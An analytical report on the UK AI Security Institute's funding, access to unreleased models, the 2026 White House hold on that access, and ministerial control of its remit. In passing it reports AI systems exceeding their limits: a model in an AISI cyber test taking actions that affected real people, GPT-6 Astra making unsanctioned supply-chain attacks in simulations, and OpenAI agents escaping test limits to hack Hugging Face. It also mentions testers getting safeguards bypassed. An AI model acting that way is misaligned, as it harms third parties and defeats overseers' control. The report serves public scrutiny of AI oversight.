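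AISI does not appear to have published a turnover rate, although it collects the numbers. Its job advert *People Data Lead* included joiners and leavers among the data the postholder would manage. The nearest comparison is the senior civil service as a whole. *Promotion avoidance, pay tourism and AI-generated applications*, a Civil Service World article on the annual review of senior pay, reports that about 18% of senior civil servants left or changed jobs in 2024 to 2025, and that turnover was especially high in digital roles. Most AISI researchers are not in the senior civil service, so these figures show the conditions AISI faces rather than how well it has kept its own staff.

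Ilott had been AISI's director for about two years when DSIT made him interim director general for AI in August 2025 (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director, and DSIT advertised for a permanent successor ten months after Ilott's move. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. AISI's careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, its first research director, as a former research director.

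Some of this movement is normal in a department, where a capable director is an obvious candidate for a bigger job nearby. The June 2026 advert asked applicants to expect to stay for at least three years, longer than either Ilott or Beaumont had stayed, but AISI said this was not a contractual requirement.

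## How the institute is funded

Parliament does not vote a separate budget for AISI. The institute's salaries, grants and contracts are paid for from the budget of its parent department, which was DSIT until July 2026. Ministers and officials therefore decide how much the institute gets, at several points in the year.

### From the Treasury to the directorate

The process starts with a spending review, in which the Treasury sets each department's budget for several years. The June 2025 review covered day-to-day spending up to 2028–29 and capital investment up to 2029–30, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), a summary for materials scientists. Most of AISI's money counts as capital investment because government accounting treats research, including researchers' salaries, as an investment. This is probably why AISI already has a figure for 2029–30.

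The review gave DSIT £2 billion to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for AI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that £240 million of this was for AISI.

DSIT then divided its research money by programme and year. In its research and development plans to 2029–30, it allocated AISI £60 million a year for four years (DSIT, 2025). It warned that these figures were only a guide, because it wanted to be able to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspent, and cut back work that fell short of expectations.

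The government then asks the House of Commons to approve each department's spending through the annual Estimates. MPs vote on a few large totals, not on individual programmes. For 2026–27 DSIT asked for £15.2 billion for capital spending and £918 million for day-to-day spending. AISI's £60 million was about 0.4% of the capital total. MPs cannot propose extra money, and they very rarely refuse what a government asks for.

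The capital total in that Estimate was £38.9 million lower than in the spending review, a difference equal to about two-thirds of AISI's annual budget. There is no sign that AISI lost any of this money, but a change of this size can be made without MPs voting on any particular programme.

Once Parliament has approved the totals, the Treasury lets the permanent secretary spend within limits that it reviews every year. According to DSIT's 2026 statement on accountability, budget holders then receive a letter stating how much they may spend and on what terms. AISI's director could spend only the money allocated through this process.

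| Stage | Who decides | How AISI could lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Spending review | The Treasury and senior ministers | A smaller settlement for the department, or a smaller sum for AISI within it |
| Research allocations | The department's ministers and officials | A decision to favour another research programme |
| Annual Estimates | The government proposes and the Commons approves | A lower total, with the department choosing what to cut |
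| Delegation | The permanent secretary and directors general | A smaller budget for the directorate |
| Changes during the year | The department and the Treasury | Money goes back to the Treasury, to another department or to another programme |

Budget changes during the year are the hardest for outsiders to follow. The government asks Parliament to approve revised totals in a Supplementary Estimate towards the end of the financial year, when the department has already spent most of its money. DSIT published memoranda explaining the main changes, including money it had returned to the Treasury or transferred to other departments. But outsiders could easily miss a cut of a few million pounds to one directorate within a much larger figure.

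### Legal authority for the spending

Parliament's annual vote makes the money available, but *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's rulebook, says that a new service the department means to keep going should normally also have specific legal authority, meaning an Act that allows the minister to do that kind of work. The rule goes back to a 1932 agreement between the Treasury and the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine how departments spend their money. Without it, a government could use the yearly Estimates to run permanent programmes that Parliament had never debated.

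A department doesn't need specific legislation to pay for ordinary administration, such as staff and offices, because the minister's common-law powers cover it. Nor does it need legislation to run a pilot for up to two years, or a continuing service that costs very little. The taskforce could perhaps have started as a temporary project in 2023, but AISI has now existed for three years and costs tens of millions of pounds a year. DSIT could argue that AISI's researchers are simply civil servants who advise ministers, but that argument is weaker for a long-term research programme that gives grants to outsiders.

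Section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965 is a more natural source of authority. It lets a secretary of state carry out or support scientific research and share the results. Most of AISI's work is research, and DSIT said in its 2023 command paper that the money would come from the government's research and development budget. But neither that paper nor DSIT's later research plans name an Act, so the link to section 5 is an inference from the kind of work AISI does.

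If the inference is right, AISI's spending has a basis in statute, even though no statute established the institute. This matters because the permanent secretary, as accounting officer, has to make sure that the department has authority for what it spends. If the permanent secretary thinks it lacks that authority, the minister has to give a written instruction before the spending can go ahead. But section 5 does not guarantee AISI's funding, because it allows ministers to pay for research but does not require them to.

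### Budgets and actual spending

The table gives planned budgets. British financial years run from April to March.

| Financial year | Planned budget | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| From 2023–24 | £100 million in total | Initial funding for the whole taskforce, including work that later stayed in DSIT |
| 2024–25 | No figure in the command paper | The amount that ministers promised to continue each year |
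| 2025–26 | £66 million | AISI |
| 2026–27 | £60 million | AISI |
| 2027–28 | £60 million | AISI |
| 2028–29 | £60 million | AISI |
| 2029–30 | £60 million | AISI |
| Years not specified | £120 million extra | AISI, from the October 2026 Budget |

The rows do not add up to AISI's total cost since 2023, because the £100 million also covered other work and the table has no separate figure for 2024–25.

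In a November 2023 command paper, ministers promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", provided AISI could show that it still needed that much public money. DSIT did not say in the paper what the amount was, who would judge the need or what evidence AISI would have to produce. A policy paper does not bind the next government, and Labour took office in July 2024.

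Labour kept the institute and funded it to the end of the decade, but at a lower level. DSIT had allocated £66 million for 2025–26. Under Labour's 2025 plan, the budget would fall to £60 million the following year, a cash cut of 9%, and stay there through 2029–30. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy about as much as £55 million did in 2025–26.

DSIT expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation. In its published table of nine programmes and organisations, only AISI and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes were due to get less in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. The European figure fell partly because a temporary guarantee scheme was winding down. For AISI, DSIT said only that the money would "maintain current operations". In mid-2026, AISI still gave its funding as £66 million a year, the previous year's allocation.

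The plan gave AISI budget figures for four years. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) noted that this was the department's first multi-year research budget since 2022, and welcomed the greater funding security. Being able to plan ahead is useful to an institute that hires many of its senior engineers on two-year contracts.

AISI's actual spending is harder to find. DSIT reported total spending of £15.5 billion in its accounts for 2025–26, and a chart there divides this between budget lines and public bodies. AISI has no entry in the chart, so its spending must be inside one of the lines for the core department, most likely the £2.5 billion for science and research. ARIA, by contrast, has its own entry and publishes its own accounts. The £66 million for 2025–26 is what DSIT planned to spend on AISI, and the actual figure could be higher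 or lower.

### The October 2026 Budget

The chancellor, John Healey, increased the institute's funding in his Budget of 28 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days earlier, promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, a 50% increase on the £240 million in the 2025 plan.

The Treasury's list of AI security measures gives no years for the £120 million, so its effect on the annual budget is uncertain. If it is spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, it would add £40 million a year and bring AISI's annual budget to £100 million. Over a longer period, the increase would be smaller.

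A month later, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a press release of 30 November, said the Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not break down the total. If the total includes all of AISI's £120 million, the institute's share is just under a quarter.

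The separate announcements don't quite add up to £500 million. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, a report for the newspaper City AM, lists these sums:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| National Agentic Security Unit, to detect and respond to AI systems acting outside their intended controls | £40 million |
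| Cyber security in public services | £24 million |

They total £479 million, which the government might have rounded up. But biosecurity does not appear in the press release, and without it the total is only £314 million.

According to the same press release, the £500 million came on top of £200 million at the last spending review. That £200 million cannot include all of AISI's allocation, which was £240 million. The government seems to have been counting a different set of programmes, perhaps mainly cyber security, so the combined £700 million should not be treated as AISI's budget.

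### Grants, partners and computing time

Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme under which AISI offered outside researchers up to £200,000 per project. AISI's budget already includes these grants.

Partners pay for research that AISI's own budget would not cover. In July 2025 the institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its partners included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The total for a fund like this is therefore more than British taxpayers contribute. The project also shows that a directorate can raise outside money without becoming a charity or a company.

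The institute also has valuable computing time, which is not listed separately in the £66 million or the £60 million. DSIT promised AISI priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. The government pays for these machines through a different programme, and has committed £1 billion to expanding it. A standalone institute would have had to negotiate for this computing time or buy it, unless ministers had offered it the same access, which they could have done.

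The help that companies announced with the 2026 Budget included up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. HM Treasury said these credits were for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, not AISI.

### Whether the form helped, and what is protected

Being in a department probably helped most at the start, because the taskforce could use DSIT's existing finance staff. A new public body would have needed to agree with the department on how it could spend its grant, which would have taken time. Ministers could still have spent the same amount.

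There is little evidence that being part of a department has increased AISI's budget since then. AISI was part of DSIT both when the department cut its annual allocation in 2025 and when the chancellor added £120 million in 2026. Ministers' priorities had changed in between, and by November the prime minister was warning publicly that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Treasury also seems willing to fund statutory bodies, since the budget of one, ARIA, was due to rise by about 80% over the years when AISI's was flat.

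A statute would not have guaranteed AISI's budget. Acts that create public bodies usually let a minister pay them grants without fixing the amount. UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, which are statutory bodies, were in the same DSIT table as AISI, with the same warning that the figures were only a guide. But a separate body would have had its own published accounts, which would make a cut easier to see, and a board that could object in public.

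AISI's money has some practical protection. Treasury rules generally stop departments from spending capital budgets on day-to-day costs, so a permanent secretary who is short of money for offices or administrative staff cannot simply take it from research. The department can still move AISI's money to another research programme. Signed contracts and grants are also awkward to cancel, and ministers who have announced a figure for AISI may not want to explain a cut.

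None of this legally guarantees AISI's funding. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to a further spending review, in which ministers could change AISI's figures for the later years of the plan. DSIT's published allocations end in March 2030.

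## Ministerial backing and access to AI models

AISI has no power to demand unreleased models from companies, so it has to offer them something they want, and ministers have to keep them willing to cooperate. This arrangement generally worked until the White House interrupted it in September 2026, although AISI and the companies had not had a public dispute.

### How voluntary access works

In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, developers and governments agreed to work together on testing. Neither commitment was legally binding on the companies. Later agreements have usually been memoranda of understanding, which record what both sides intend to do and are not normally legally binding either. Labour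 ministers have talked of making such agreements binding, but they have not done so.

Access is voluntary, so the company decides which version of a model AISI gets, and when. The version matters because a publicly released model refuses many dangerous requests, and testers who use it may learn more about its safeguards than about what it could do without them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI used the company's Claude Mythos 5 model with its cyber safeguards switched off. AISI had also left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

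AISI published a report on this on 4 August 2026, and in October the institute and the company published separate investigations side by side. A company that gives AISI this kind of access therefore risks the testers finding something embarrassing and making it public.

In return, the company gets free testing by specialists. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the government worked directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before the systems came into wide use. The large developers have their own testers, but an outside team will try different attacks, and a weakness is much easier to fix before launch.

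AISI can also draw on knowledge that companies cannot buy. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (February 2025), Kyle said that the institute's scientists were building on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. Narayan said in a written answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the institute worked with the national security community as well as with companies. An AI company can hire biologists, but it cannot easily find out what the intelligence agencies know about people trying to make a weapon. In principle, AISI can design a test using that knowledge and tell the company how its model did without revealing it.

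The value of the government's goodwill is harder to measure. When DSIT announced the institute's new name in February 2025, its press release quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He promised to keep working closely with AISI and said he looked forward to exploring how Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could help government agencies improve public services. There is no evidence that one depended on the other. But the government is a large potential customer and could also regulate the company, so Anthropic has two reasons to stay on good terms with ministers. A university laboratory could offer a developer expert testing but not the government's goodwill.

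Ministers contribute mainly by getting chief executives to agree to give access. After that, the testers have to be good enough for the companies to want them back. The government tends to credit the testers. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had early access because developers respected it. That is probably part of the reason, but the developers made their first promises to Sunak before the institute existed.

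American government testers also rely on agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the US government had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Unlike the UK government, the US government has legal powers over American companies that it can use when agreement fails, and it used some of them in June.

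### The Lords exchange of 16 June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a directive against two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both. It had put more safeguards on Fable 5, the version for general release. On 16 June peers questioned the government about AI and national security. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the transcript.

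The minister said that AISI was one of only a few organisations that had access to both models before release. A peer replied that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off access for everyone who was not a US citizen. Another peer saw no hidden agenda and thought the Americans had found security flaws and used the law available to them. The minister said that the models were by then unavailable everywhere, including in the United States.

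A third peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their public launch, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer asked the minister to accept that voluntary co-operation was "wholly insufficient" for models this capable, and said the government should legislate to give AISI the power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in the UK.

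The minister confirmed AISI had tested the models before launch, but neither confirmed nor disputed the findings. She said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators, and that many basic precautions would make the new capabilities less effective. On legislation, she repeated that sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks. She did not say whether AISI should have the power the peer had proposed.

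Later in the exchange, a peer asked whether the government had pressed Anthropic to fix the weakness, and said the company had at first seemed reluctant. The minister replied that AISI focused on its "great relationships with frontier developers", which let it test models and give feedback.

If the third peer's account is right, voluntary access worked, in that AISI got the models and found weaknesses in them, but Anthropic still went ahead with the launch. Only a legal power over the launch would have changed that, not a power to demand models. Such a power would make AISI, or whichever body held it, a regulator. Ministers had said in 2023 that AISI would not be one.

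But the peer's account does not establish how serious the weaknesses were or whether Anthropic had fixed any of them before the launch. Testers often find some way round a model's safeguards, so the finding alone does not prove the release was reckless.

### The White House request

The American restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were temporary, but the White House remained interested in who could use new models. In late June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a limited rollout was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before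 release* (2026) reports that officials met technology leaders on 4 August to finalise a pre-release security review of advanced models. The review would cover only closed models, which their developers keep under tight control.

The events that affected AISI directly took place over the following six weeks or so.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI |
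| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tests that week |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision |
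| 12 October | British ministers announce that AISI is evaluating the latest models |

So AISI had already missed testing one model, Mythos 5.1, before anyone reported a request. Anthropic released the model only to approved partners. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had given access to similar organisations in the United States. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

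Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's response that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Neither side complained in public. AISI had published its report on Mythos 5's behaviour only four weeks earlier, but none of these reports links the two events, and Anthropic pointed to the US government in its own explanation.

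The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which summarises Politico's reporting, says a senior official explained that the administration wanted to test new models first to make sure US systems were secure before partners received them. The official's reason was that "they're American companies", and the official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

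That last claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's record. The institute had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch, and Astra in the week of its release. The claim could be true if American testers had tested each model first, but it does not explain why Britain's access to Mythos 5.1 was different.

Anthropic appeared to have complied by the time Politico published its story. OpenAI's response is less clear because the company declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to the three models launched on 22 September and called it the institute's second blow that month.

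AISI did not stop work. On 28 September it published results on Astra, reporting that in simulations the model made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had, but OpenAI had released Astra more than three weeks earlier. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, at least in the form that customers get. AISI stood to lose the chance to test models before launch, when a developer can still change the model or delay the launch. Regaining access later could not make up for this loss for a model released during the hold.

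### What ended the hold

The hold is usually said to have lasted 17 days, the figure Cavanaugh and Camilleri give. That matches the gap between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October. But the White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, and AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report. The exact start and end dates of the hold are not public.

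In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) relays the Telegraph's account that the administration restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes. This is the most direct evidence that a minister ended the hold, but it leaves out whom Narayan spoke to, what he offered and why the Americans agreed. Reuters, covering the Telegraph report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), said representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to requests for comment.

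The British government's own announcement was more careful. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI's scientists were now rigorously evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". That wording fits the Telegraph's story, but it does not mention a hold or claim that Narayan's lobbying ended one. Ministers did not name the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them or whether any were still unreleased.

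The reversal has other possible explanations. The White House may have finished reviewing the new models, which it had said it wanted to do before partners saw them. American policy was also changing. Reuters took the reversal as a sign of a softer attitude to international work on AI safety, and noted that two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Burnham had met Trump in New York on 22 September, but none of these accounts mentions them discussing AISI.

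Lobbying by ministers probably helped. The Telegraph's account is specific, the government confirmed that it had worked with the Americans, and the timing fits. How much it helped is unclear because nobody on the American side has explained the decision.

### Whether a statute would have changed the outcome

Statutory status would have made no difference. If Parliament had set AISI up as a separate corporation, the White House could have made the same request and Anthropic could have agreed just as easily.

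A statutory power to demand models might have made some difference, depending on the model. If an Act had barred companies from offering a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it, OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily have ignored it, because they have offices in London and many British customers. Politico and Reuters describe the White House's intervention as a request, though Butcher calls it an order. A company with a legal duty in Britain would have had a good reason to refuse a request, or to press the Americans to finish their review quickly so that it could start selling in Britain. One drawback is that British customers might have had to wait longer for new models.

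But this law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. Parliament could pass a broader law covering any developer that does business in the country, wherever it offers the model, but this would be hard to enforce against the wishes of the US government. In June the US government had used export restrictions to cut foreign users off from two models. If it did this again, a developer would have to break either American or British law, and an American company would almost certainly obey its own government.

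Britain has found that information powers can be hard to enforce abroad. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information. 4chan had already gone to a US court to dispute Ofcom's authority. An AI developer with British staff and customers has much more to lose than 4chan, but the value of a legal power still depends on what the company would lose by defying it.

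Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London, although its parent company is American. A British power would be easiest to use with DeepMind, but that is also where the UK would have needed it least in September, because the first reports of the White House request named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Goodwill against legal powers

The argument for relying on ministers is that a company can obey a law while giving very little help. An Act could oblige it to provide a model, but AISI also needs the right version and engineers who will answer questions about it, and Parliament would find it difficult to specify all of this in advance. Companies that see AISI as a useful partner may offer more than a statute would require. Whatever ended the hold in October, Britain regained access within weeks, far sooner than it could have passed an Act.

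On the day he confirmed that testing was under way, Narayan (2026) also argued, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that laws do not work without expert institutions. His example was that Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills achieved little until the government created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The example is a good one, but it also supports the case for statutory powers. The inspectors did not depend on the mill owners' goodwill, because the Act that created their posts also gave them the power to enter factories.

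Events in the autumn also exposed a weakness in ministerial backing. AISI's access depended on the companies, British ministers and the White House, and the White House could interrupt it even while ministers and the companies were on good terms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. They want it to do more work that does not depend on seeing models early, such as helping British firms that test AI systems and researching ways to verify developers' claims about their models.

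Politicians may come to matter even more to this access. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at AISI's American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to a White House office. With AISI now in the Cabinet Office and its counterpart closer to the White House, disputes over access could quickly reach the two countries' leaders. This helps when the leaders get on, but otherwise a British minister can only ask the US government to reconsider.

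A power to demand models would be most useful in a more ordinary dispute, where a developer selling in Britain refused to let AISI test its model and the US government did not object to the testing. In June AISI had the models but no say over their release, and in September the White House objected, so neither episode was a dispute of this kind. Ministers still have no say over releases. In his October announcement, Narayan told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but they were free to ignore this advice.

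## Who controls the institute's remit and publications

Ministers help AISI get access to models, and they also make the final decision on what it studies and what it tells the public. Under the Carltona principle, the decisions of AISI's officials are legally the minister's own, so a minister can make any of them personally. In practice, ministers make a few and leave the rest to the institute's leaders.

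| Decision | Who normally takes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | The minister or the prime minister | Peter Kyle ruled out work on bias in 2025 |
| Name | The minister | Kyle changed "Safety" to "Security" |
| Chair and vice-chair | Ministers | Jade Leung became vice-chair in September 2026 |
| Director | Officials, through civil service recruitment | The competition advertised in June 2026 |
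| Research topics | AISI's leaders, within ministers' priorities | Kyle set up a team on criminal misuse |
| Test results and papers | AISI's leaders, unless a minister steps in | The first results, in May 2024, left out the models' names |
| Advice to ministers | The minister who receives it | Andy Burnham had a letter from the directors published |

AISI has never promised to publish everything. In a note on its methods, written when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. AISI also says it cannot release them all because they often contain sensitive material. In the same note, it called itself an independent evaluator, which can only mean independent of the companies, because the institute was part of a department.

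The danger of publishing some findings is a good reason for secrecy. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts getting a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax, and the newspaper agreed not to name the system. But an outsider who notices a gap in the published results cannot tell whether the missing finding was dangerous, commercially awkward for a developer or embarrassing for a minister.

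The institute has become more open about which models it tests. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that the first published results were partial and identified the five models only by colour, so readers could not tell whose safeguards had failed. In April 2026 AISI published findings on a named model, Anthropic's Mythos, six days after the company announced it.

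### What limits ministers

The first limit is the Civil Service Code, which is required by the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 and forms part of every civil servant's terms of employment. Under the code, officials must base their advice on evidence and not ignore inconvenient facts, and they can complain to the Civil Service Commission if asked to break it. But they must not disclose government information without authority, and they are expected to carry out lawful decisions they disagree with. So a minister cannot properly make a researcher write that a dangerous model is safe, but can usually decide not to publish the finding that it is dangerous.

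Freedom of information law gives the public some access to unpublished findings. Anyone can ask a department for information it holds, including AISI's, and the department normally has 20 working days to reply. It can refuse on several grounds that closely fit AISI's work, including national security, commercial interests, information that a company gave in confidence, and research that the department still intends to publish. For some of these grounds, the department must weigh the public interest in disclosure, and a requester can complain to the Information Commissioner. The process can take many months, and it works best for someone who already knows that a document exists.

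Select committees of MPs can call for evidence in public, but under the government's own rules, civil servants who appear before them speak for ministers and under their direction. Committees also tend to write to the minister. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent its questions to the minister, Kanishka Narayan. It asked, among other things, whether developers were testing their models well enough before release, a question AISI's staff could probably have answered better than he could.

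The Business and Trade Committee also had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to complain that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months without confirmation (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne wrote that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament, and copied the letter to Narayan. The government's reorganisation during those weeks may have caused the delay, and Byrne did not suggest that a minister had ordered it. Still, the committee needed AISI's evidence to finish an inquiry and could do little except complain.

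The National Audit Office, which audits departments for Parliament, has a legal right to see their papers, so it could examine AISI's unpublished records in a way that an MP cannot. But it examines how well departments spend money, and the law bars it from questioning the merits of a policy. For example, it could report that AISI's tests were poor value, but not that ministers were wrong to exclude a subject from them.

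### February 2025: from Safety to Security

Kyle, then technology secretary, did not need Parliament's approval to rename the institute. He announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three months after promising to make the institute independent of his department. The House of Commons was in recess, and he told Parliament ten days later, on the day it returned. His written statement used the first person: "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute."

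Kyle made several substantive changes at the same time. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's press release, announced that he was launching a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, in a letter that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. He probably had Chinese models in mind, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong one a few weeks before.

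Yet Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". He told Parliament that the new name better matched the priorities the team had always had, and that other parts of DSIT were dealing with bias. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said in the press release that the institute had focused on security from the start. As chair, Hogarth was well placed to know this, but ministers had appointed him and were unlikely to have quoted him if he had disagreed.

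The institute's founding document, a November 2023 command paper, does not fit this account very well. In it, DSIT wrote that both safety and security were in scope. It listed four areas for early testing, including societal impacts, which covered biased outputs and systemic discrimination. DSIT also suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias. A minister told Parliament in 2025 that the institute's work did not centre on bias, although ministers had told Parliament in 2023 that it was one of the institute's subjects.

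Kyle's account fits the published research better. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, introduced test results for publicly available models in four areas: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. The table compares the 2023 plan with those results and with work AISI has described since the renaming.

| Subject | In the 2023 plan | In the May 2024 results | Since February 2025 |
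|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a comparison of open and closed models |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, including whether models notice that they are being tested |
| Persuasion | Yes | No | Yes, including a study in the journal *Science* |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | Ruled out as a focus |

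The renaming did not visibly interrupt any of the four subjects in the May 2024 results. The persuasion research is the most surprising of the four to have continued, because the 2023 plan put persuasion under societal impacts alongside bias, which ministers later excluded. The AI Security Institute still featured the persuasion study on its home page in October 2026, and the work included experiments on whether chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

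The comparison cannot account for research that was never started. The institute had been publishing test results for less than a year when Kyle renamed it, and it might otherwise have studied bias later. After February 2025, an AISI researcher who wanted to study discrimination would have had to argue against the minister's stated policy.

Some critics thought the change was larger. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* linked it to a wider turn towards growth without regulation, and reported that the institute would drop bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" in favour of cyber security and crime. It was wrong about the risks of AI. Kyle's letter to Onwurah ended with the risk that models themselves might cause harm, as well as people misusing them, and AISI has continued to study that risk.

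Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. She welcomed signs that AISI might examine the dangers of using AI in defence, where models could be hacked or leak the sensitive data they were trained on. But she feared that superficial tests, carried out "under the banner of security", would clear such systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

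The government had announced one of those partnerships that same day, in the press release that renamed the institute. The agreement was with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, and another DSIT unit, Sovereign AI, had negotiated it. The two sides would share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research, and the government said it wanted similar agreements with other leading companies to raise productivity. AISI was not a party to the deal, as far as the announcement shows, but the same minister was responsible for both units and presented their news together.

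### November 2026: the letter to the prime minister

The second case concerns advice rather than remit. On Sunday 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the speed of AI progress. He was due to appear the next day before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of part of the session. Burnham told MPs that he had received the letter the day before, read out two passages and said he would publish the rest that afternoon.

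The directors' central finding was that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence that this is speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their main warning, that unless something changes, AI may become more capable faster than people learn to supervise and control it. They said they were also highly uncertain about this.

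They gave two reasons why waiting for proof would be risky. First, current safety techniques have "significant limitations" (letter quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026), and no reliable evidence shows that they will be good enough for much more capable systems. Second, clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way.

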